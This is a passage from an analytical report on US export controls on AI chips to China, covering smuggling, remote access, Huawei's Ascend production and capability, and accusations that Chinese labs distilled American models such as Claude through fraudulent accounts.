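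The last condition requires chips made in Taiwan to pass through the United States on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this route lets Washington collect its 25% as an import tariff. The policy doesn't cover shipments from other countries or to Chinese companies' data centres abroad, and BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for these. A Chinese company could therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai more easily than for the same chips in Singapore, even though American officials might find them easier to inspect in Singapore.

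The 50% cap limits China's share of H200s but does little to limit its total computing power. The more H200s American customers have bought, the more Nvidia is allowed to send to China. American customers can also buy newer chips.

### What Nvidia still sells to China

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping AI chips to China under these licences and had left them out of its forecast, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. She said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Blackwell chips were never eligible under the new policy. Nvidia can still sell less powerful products that need no licence, such as many chips for games and cars.

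In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. American reluctance was probably not the main cause of the slow start. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

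Beijing limited imports of the H200 chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. AsiaOne reported that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and that around 600,000 more were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

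The reported figure of 600,000 stored chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 each, that many chips would cost $18 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the reported number may be too high. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under the 50% cap Nvidia would also have needed to ship at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

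### Smuggling

Smugglers usually buy through a company in a country where the sale needs no licence, or claim a false end user, and then send the servers on to China. In a case the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, a network centred on a Texas company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

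Estimates of the total trade in restricted chips are much larger than the amounts in cases that reach court. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a trade worth billions of dollars. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips if each draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling.

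American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm with close ties to China, of illegally sending Nvidia chips there. The company bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* It also rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was legal. Renting and smuggling look alike to the seller, because both begin with a large order for a data centre in Southeast Asia.

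BIS has responded by extending its controls to more countries along the route. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter licensing. An earlier plan also covered Norway and South Africa, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026).

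A licence requirement lets officials question a buyer before the chips leave, but it does not show where the chips are a year later. Smugglers can also move to a country the requirement does not cover.

### Foreign subsidiaries

A Chinese company could also buy the chips through a subsidiary abroad. BIS closed this route in November 2023 by requiring a licence for any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is.

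The withdrawal of the diffusion rule accidentally cast doubt on the older rule about subsidiaries. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved that older rule into a new section of the regulations, as part of the worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement in May 2025, exporters could argue that the subsidiary rule had lapsed too.

BIS rejected that reading a year later. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, states that the requirement predates the diffusion rule and had applied throughout. But the guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define the term. The guidance therefore made new purchases riskier but did not take away the computing power that subsidiaries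 had built up during the year of uncertainty.

### Remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent computing power on chips abroad that could not legally be shipped to China. An engineer in Hangzhou, for example, could train a model on such chips in Malaysia. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, because the customer receives no controlled product. It confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

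Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres by November 2025, according to a Financial Times report that 황 cites. The Singaporean data centre company DayOne earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believed to be ByteDance. The release of Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and by August officials were identifying which of them rented Nvidia chips there, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

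The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented capacity abroad makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could have reached 32% in 2027 (cited in Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together probably supply almost half of China's AI compute. If the two estimates use similar definitions, smuggled chips supply about a quarter.

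### The rule of November 2026

An interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it, took effect on 19 November. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS regulation.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. This mechanism is less direct than treating remote access itself as an export, which is how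 AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule. BIS decides each application individually, so the rule is not a complete ban.

"A large amount" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s (at 15,800 TPP each) or about 330 B200s. Garcia Herrero considers this limit low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting chips between buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

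A company could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 below the limit. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, so 760 chips would need about five months. At the same speed, those chips would need about 14 months to pretrain V4 Pro, too long for a company that wants to stay near the frontier. The limit restricts inference less. Chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly, but each customer's request can go to a different data centre, so a company could rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected suppliers. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models abroad.

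Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future chip supplies, a more serious threat to an operator that plans to expand than to one that already has all the chips it wants. Commercial recommendation systems, which choose products or videos for users, are exempt. An operator that rents chips to ByteDance may therefore have to find out whether ByteDance is using them to rank videos or to train a language model.

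The effects began before the deadline. Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Supermicro that it would temporarily stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to an industry source cited in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Lenders also delayed a loan extension for a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule.

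### The case that the controls slow China

Chinese companies pay smugglers and rent chips thousands of kilometres away, which is good evidence that they cannot get enough computing power at home. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55% to 75% below the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. DeepSeek's admission that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro widely is further evidence of a shortage.

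The earlier example, in which the compute needed to reach the frontier quadruples each year, gives a rough idea of what the November rule could achieve. A laboratory left with a share s of its compute falls back by

12 × ln(1/s) / ln 4 months

If China lost all the capacity it rents abroad, s would be 0.77 and the additional lag would be a little over two months. If it had neither rented nor smuggled chips, s would be about 0.5 and the additional lag would be six months. These figures assume that every laboratory loses the same share and finds no replacement. Moonshot or ByteDance may depend on rented chips far more than average, so the effect on the companies nearest the frontier could be larger. A rule about future shipments also could not produce the six-month lag for now, because it would not remove smuggled chips already in China.

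If the estimates are right that almost half of China's AI compute comes from rented and smuggled chips, the capability lag measured so far arose under leaky controls, and stricter ones might lengthen it. Supporters of the controls take this as a reason to enforce them better. Sceptics can reply that four years of amendments have not closed the leaks and that each new rule regulates more of other countries' commerce.

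### The case that the controls backfire

Opponents have warned since the first rules that Chinese suppliers would replace American ones. A member of Congress relayed one such warning in comments that BIS answered in 2023. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, has made the argument most prominently, and in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that American companies earn revenue and keep some influence over how the technology develops if Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, whereas developers who have to use Huawei's chips improve Huawei's software and fund its work on better chips.

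The commercial cost is easier to measure than the loss of influence. Huang estimated in May 2025 that China's AI chip market would be worth about $50 billion a year within two or three years. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the best-documented quarter, an annual rate of less than $10 billion. Washington's rules account for only part of the difference, since Beijing also restricted imports.

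Beijing's restrictions weaken Huang's argument. When Washington allowed H200 sales, China let in only small numbers because it wanted to depend less on American technology, even though its companies were short of computing power. Looser export rules might not have kept China on Nvidia's chips. But the controls may have helped create that desire for independence. Chinese buyers had lost access to the H100 in 2022, the H800 in 2023 and, for three months in 2025, the H20. A government that expects a fourth interruption has good reason to support its own suppliers.

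The new rule adds to that pressure. An industry source told Yicai Global that Chinese companies would build data centres with domestic servers in 2027 even if this was slower and less profitable, because none of the large internet companies dared to fall behind. That would bring Chinese chipmakers more orders and speed up their development. It is hard to say how much of their growth the controls have caused, since Beijing had already set a goal of self-sufficiency in chips in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the first controls.

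The controls can both slow Chinese AI development and speed up the growth of China's chip industry, but over different periods. Chinese laboratories lose computing power as soon as a supply is cut off, while a chip factory takes years to build. The controls are therefore most useful if the next two or three years decide the competition. If it lasts decades, a stronger Chinese chip industry may outweigh a few months' delay.

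The rule may reduce American influence most in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the data centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, or 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and are considering selling all four, and the rule could lower the price. Chen Jingwei, a data centre specialist, told Yicai Global that operators would look for customers outside China or try other chips, including Chinese ones, though these still need time to mature.

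## China's own chips and how much computing power they supply

Chinese companies that cannot get enough American chips turn mainly to Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics group in Shenzhen that designs the Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, with less than 4% of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia ships that year. The main limit on Huawei's output in 2026 is the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

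### Making the processor

An AI chip combines one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory placed beside them. Huawei designs the dies for its chips, and China's leading contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), makes a growing share of them. TSMC in Taiwan made many of the earlier ones, 2.9 million by SemiAnalysis's count, so Huawei's past sales overstate what China can make by itself.

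SMIC's main handicap is lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. To print fine patterns, SMIC has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest generation of chips, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep about a two-to-one lead until 2030.

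Defects are especially costly on large dies. If they are spread evenly, the share of dies without a defect is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone processors with an area of 137 square millimetres work, which makes D about 0.0026. At that rate only 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, but 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Those are roughly the sizes of the dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and in its successor, the Ascend 950. Each chip has two.

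Huawei also sells imperfect parts. It sorts dies and memory by quality and pairs the weaker dies with the weaker memory in slower versions of the 950, according to Shan and Patel's SemiAnalysis article *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026).

SMIC can probably make enough dies for Huawei for now. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% work, one wafer yields about 25 two-die chips, and 1.5 million chips take 60,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, so Huawei would need about a tenth of a year's production. SMIC has other customers and its true yield is secret, but the margin is large.

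### Why memory limits output in 2026

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, has only begun to replace it. At the end of 2025, CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for this kind of memory, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use 30,000 a month by the end of 2026.

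Huawei has responded by making two versions of the 950 with the same dies. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for processing a customer's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for training models and generating text. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026.

| Chip | Units | Probable source of memory |
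|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpile, plus memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory made in China |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Huawei also calls the 950PR's memory high-bandwidth, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the kind used in phones, judging by its speed and a photograph of the chip. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate because they rest on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

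Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says supply now limits Ascend sales more than demand does. In an interview published in 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026), he said he expected supply to catch up with demand in about 2029 worldwide and somewhat later in China.

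### Connecting the chips and programming them

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's Blackwell racks join 72 chips, each able to send 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips at about 400 gigabytes per second each. According to TechRadar's *No Nvidia?*, CloudMatrix has nearly twice the computing power of a Blackwell rack but uses almost four times the electricity. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reported that Huawei had installed more than 1,000 of these systems by September 2026.

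A newer Huawei design connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Each chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes per second into the network, but data for a distant chip has to pass through links that many chips share. Actual speed therefore depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge that.

Software has been a serious obstacle. Most AI developers learned to program with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

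Conditions have improved since then. The Ascend 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, and on 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. Huawei says outsiders now make up 61% of the developers working on CANN.

### Ascend chips compared with Nvidia's

The table combines Epoch AI's figures for the Ascend chips with Nvidia's specifications. The power figures are approximate and include each chip's share of the power used by the server and network. Those for the Ascend chips are derived from Epoch AI's estimates for a Huawei data centre.

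| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB per second) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 128 | 3,200 | 1.5 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 144 | 4,000 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 4,800 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.3 to 2.5 | 180 to 192 | 8,000 | 2.0 |

The 950DT looks slower than the older 910C partly because its dies are smaller. The comparison also uses 16-bit arithmetic for the 910C and 8-bit for the 950DT. The 950DT works directly with the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses to train its models, while the 910C can run those models only after they are converted.

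Huawei's chips are much closer to Nvidia's in memory speed than in calculating speed. Nvidia's B200 calculates about five times as fast as Huawei's 950DT but reads memory only twice as fast. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs $20,000 and that the B300, a later Blackwell chip, costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT but the same memory speed per dollar.

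Estimates of the 950DT's energy use conflict. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, calculates that it uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells with its own processor. He also estimates that the GB300 generates tokens about three times as fast. The 950DT would then draw about a third as much power as the GB300, well below the 1.8 kilowatts in the table.

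### Total output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. For 2026, it estimates 1.5 million for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Analysts add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Nvidia's chips are about seven times as powerful on average, so the 2026 totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, its total is still only 6% of Nvidia's.

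The ratio between China and the United States is different, because Nvidia sells to customers all over the world, Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and China has other chipmakers and a large stock of American chips. But Huawei's output is small enough that even modest imports matter. The roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold to China in one quarter supply about as much computing power as Huawei produces in a month.

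Baidu's chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, makes Kunlun chips, and Baidu announced in April 2025 that it had connected 30,000 of them in one cluster. Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head designs chips mainly for Alibaba's own cloud. A T-Head chip that Chinese state television showed in September 2025 had 96 gigabytes of memory and specifications close to those of Nvidia's H20. Another Chinese designer, Cambricon, shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Cunningham.

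These companies compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory, so their output doesn't simply add to Huawei's. Their chips also use different software and connections, so a laboratory can't easily combine them to train one model. It can use them for experiments and serving customers, and keep its Ascend chips for the main training run.

Nobody outside China has a reliable figure for the country's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found the uncertainty so great that it urged Washington to make cloud companies identify their customers. Official Chinese figures are hard to convert into numbers of chips. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) put the computing capacity of Inner Mongolia, a northern region with many data centres, at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times the level two years earlier. That equals about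 367,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many if it is for 8-bit.

### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated for Epoch AI that Huawei's large campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

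Cottier and Bye began with satellite images. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. They left out one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. They estimated that four buildings in the other two zones could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred colours that suggested spinning fans helped show that three of the four buildings were in use.

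Cottier and Bye inferred the mix of chips in the buildings from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that the company installed chips four months after selling them. Their estimate was 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power in use at 170 megawatts, assuming that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported average for the surrounding district.

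Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, or about 3% to 12% of the figure for Colossus 2, if that figure is right. The images can't show which chips are inside or whether they train models or serve customers. Horinger may not be China's largest site, because Cottier and Bye found two others that probably match or slightly exceed it.

Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C and 600,000 Ascend 910B chips by the end of March 2026. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, the chips Huawei sold amount to about 920,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.1 million at Colossus 2 alone.

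### How much China's electricity helps

China can supply power for inefficient chips more easily than it can make efficient ones. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity, a Chinese data centre would need about 2.4 gigawatts to match Colossus 2, compared with about 1 gigawatt using B200s. The extra 1.4 gigawatts, used all year, would be just over 0.1 per cent of China's electricity consumption.

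But such a site would also need about 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, as many as Huawei will make in all of 2026. Cheap power doesn't make up for that shortage. It also saves little money per chip, since a 910C drawing 1.5 kilowatts would use less than $1,000 of electricity a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Through 2026, chips have been scarcer than electricity in China. Electricity would matter more if Chinese chip production grew quickly while American companies waited for power plants and grid connections. Chips in the United States would then stand idle, and China could use every chip it made.

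### Running models on Ascend chips

Huawei's chips are more competitive in inference than in training, because memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed in inference. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training. Training needs more arithmetic, and all the chips must keep exchanging results, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

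DeepSeek now runs part of its commercial service on Huawei hardware. In December 2026 it published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said these chips already handled substantial traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for the first output token was 277 milliseconds, and the model then generated about 138 tokens per second for each user.

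Those are good speeds for customers. However, the chips had already processed and cached most of the input, so the short wait is weak evidence of how fast they process new text. DeepSeek's figures don't include the number of chips the service used or the cost per token. The code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which suggests that DeepSeek still uses both.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the schedule depends on Huawei's production. DeepSeek intends to use the cluster for inference and has no current plans to train models on it.

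### Training models on Ascend chips

In June 2026, a team from Huawei and several research institutes in Shenzhen post-trained DeepSeek's V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Shenzhen's government (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the algorithm stores a correction and other running values for each one. At that rate, V4 Pro needs roughly 26 terabytes, the full memory of 200 chips, plus space for the text itself.

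The project showed that the chips and software can train a very large model. It provides much less evidence about pretraining, which took nearly all the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. DeepSeek was not among the organisations the Shenzhen government named.

The best evidence on pretraining with Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company. Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations, close to the figure for V4 Pro. Meituan says its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar.

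Chinese chips can therefore pretrain a model as large as DeepSeek's biggest, if Meituan's account is accurate. But LongCat performs only at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. The chips may not be the reason, since data and training methods also affect performance. Meituan has not published how long the run took or how often machines failed.

No developer has shown that it pretrained a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but Huawei did not say for which stage. American officials say V4 was trained on smuggled Nvidia chips. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

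Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pretrain a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while the same number of GB300s would need about five days. But the final run may take only a fifth of the computing power that a laboratory spends on developing a model, in which case the laboratory would need its Ascend cluster for much of a year.

### Beijing's pressure to avoid Nvidia

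The Chinese government has pushed companies towards domestic chips even while they were short of computing power. In September 2025 it decided to block companies from using Nvidia processors, according to Asia Times. Huawei published a three-year plan for its Ascend chips soon afterwards. Beijing continued the policy after Washington relaxed its own rules, limiting imports of H200 chips.

Xu gave the main argument for this policy in his October interview. He said China could not depend on a supplier that agreed to sell it a chip one day and refused the next, and should accept somewhat worse chips to end that uncertainty. Xu believes Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, but only among sales Huawei can count, which would not include smuggled chips.

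SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next generation of models after R1. A company that uses 950DTs instead of H200s needs about twice as many chips to do the same amount of arithmetic, and Huawei can't make enough of them. The Chinese government is in effect accepting slower progress at Chinese laboratories now in return for a supply of chips that the United States can't cut off.

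### How far behind China is

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which appeared in late 2024. Huawei plans to gain ground by stacking layers of circuits, but the first Ascend chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent. Even if China's memory makers expanded about 18-fold by 2030, Huawei's output that year would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

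The Council on Foreign Relations argues that this gap is a reason for Washington to keep its export controls. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Shan and Patel are more optimistic about Huawei. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software "in 2028 or even 2027". They think the companies need each other, since Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power elsewhere.

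Both forecasts could come true. Epoch AI compares the total output of two chipmakers, while Shan and Patel consider one laboratory, DeepSeek, which uses computing power unusually efficiently and which Huawei has good reason to supply first. The 50,000 chips in Cunningham's example are less than a sixth of the estimated production of 950DTs in 2026. DeepSeek could therefore stop depending on Nvidia and still fall further behind American laboratories, which could complete the same training run about ten times in the time DeepSeek took to complete it once.

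The main disagreement is about software. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA, while Shan and Patel call Huawei's software and tools mature. DeepSeek's commercial service supports Shan and Patel's view on inference, but no Chinese laboratory has published comparable evidence for training a frontier model. Xu expects Huawei to deliver large training systems built from 950DTs in volume around the end of 2026, and many Chinese developers to train on them in 2027. Huawei has also moved up its next training chip, the 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, but this will not help much if there is too little memory to build the chip in quantity.

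## Training on the outputs of American models

A laboratory short of chips can save computing power through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this with American models on a large scale. If distillation explains most of China's progress, the narrow gap between the best Chinese and American models is weak evidence that Chinese developers can do without American technology.

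### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google made distillation widely known in 2015. In their version, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible answer. If a text begins "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and "Melbourne" 2%. An ordinary training text contains only the word that somebody wrote, while the probabilities also show which wrong answers are more plausible than others.

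The training algorithm brings the student's probabilities q close to the teacher's probabilities p by minimising

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where the sum covers all tokens the models can produce. Developers often flatten the probabilities first, by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. With T = 2, the teacher's 90%, 8% and 2% become about 69%, 21% and 10%, and the less likely answers have more influence on the student.

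A company has these probabilities for its own models, but commercial services usually return only text, sometimes with a few of the top probabilities. A competitor therefore collects written answers and trains its model to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. A hundred answers about Australia's capital would contain "Canberra" about 90 times, so a very large collection carries much the same information as the probabilities, though the student needs many more examples to learn it.

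A teacher model can also generate exercises or grade the student model's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning.

### Why rivals object to a common technique

Developers routinely distil their own models, as DeepSeek did for V4.1 Flash. OpenAI offers distillation to its customers as a service, according to *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). The method works especially well for small models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers in January 2025 solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics contest. A Qwen model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

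When a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs, the dispute is about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The developer also benefits from expensive research very cheaply. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $125,000 at the advertised output price of Claude Opus 5.

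Critics see a double standard, because American developers trained their own models on books and websites without asking most of the authors. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that American companies also build products on Chinese open-weight models. This parallel is weaker, since the Chinese developers published those models for others to use.

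### The accusations

OpenAI said within days of R1's release in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. A year later it told US lawmakers about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026).

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The exchanges came through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026).

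Anthropic's figures grew again in September. The table combines all three sets, with the September figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic describes almost all the figures as minimums.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before 23 February 2026 | 150,000 | unknown |
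| Moonshot | before 23 February 2026 | 3.4 million | unknown |
| MiniMax | before 23 February 2026 | 13 million | unknown |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
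| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

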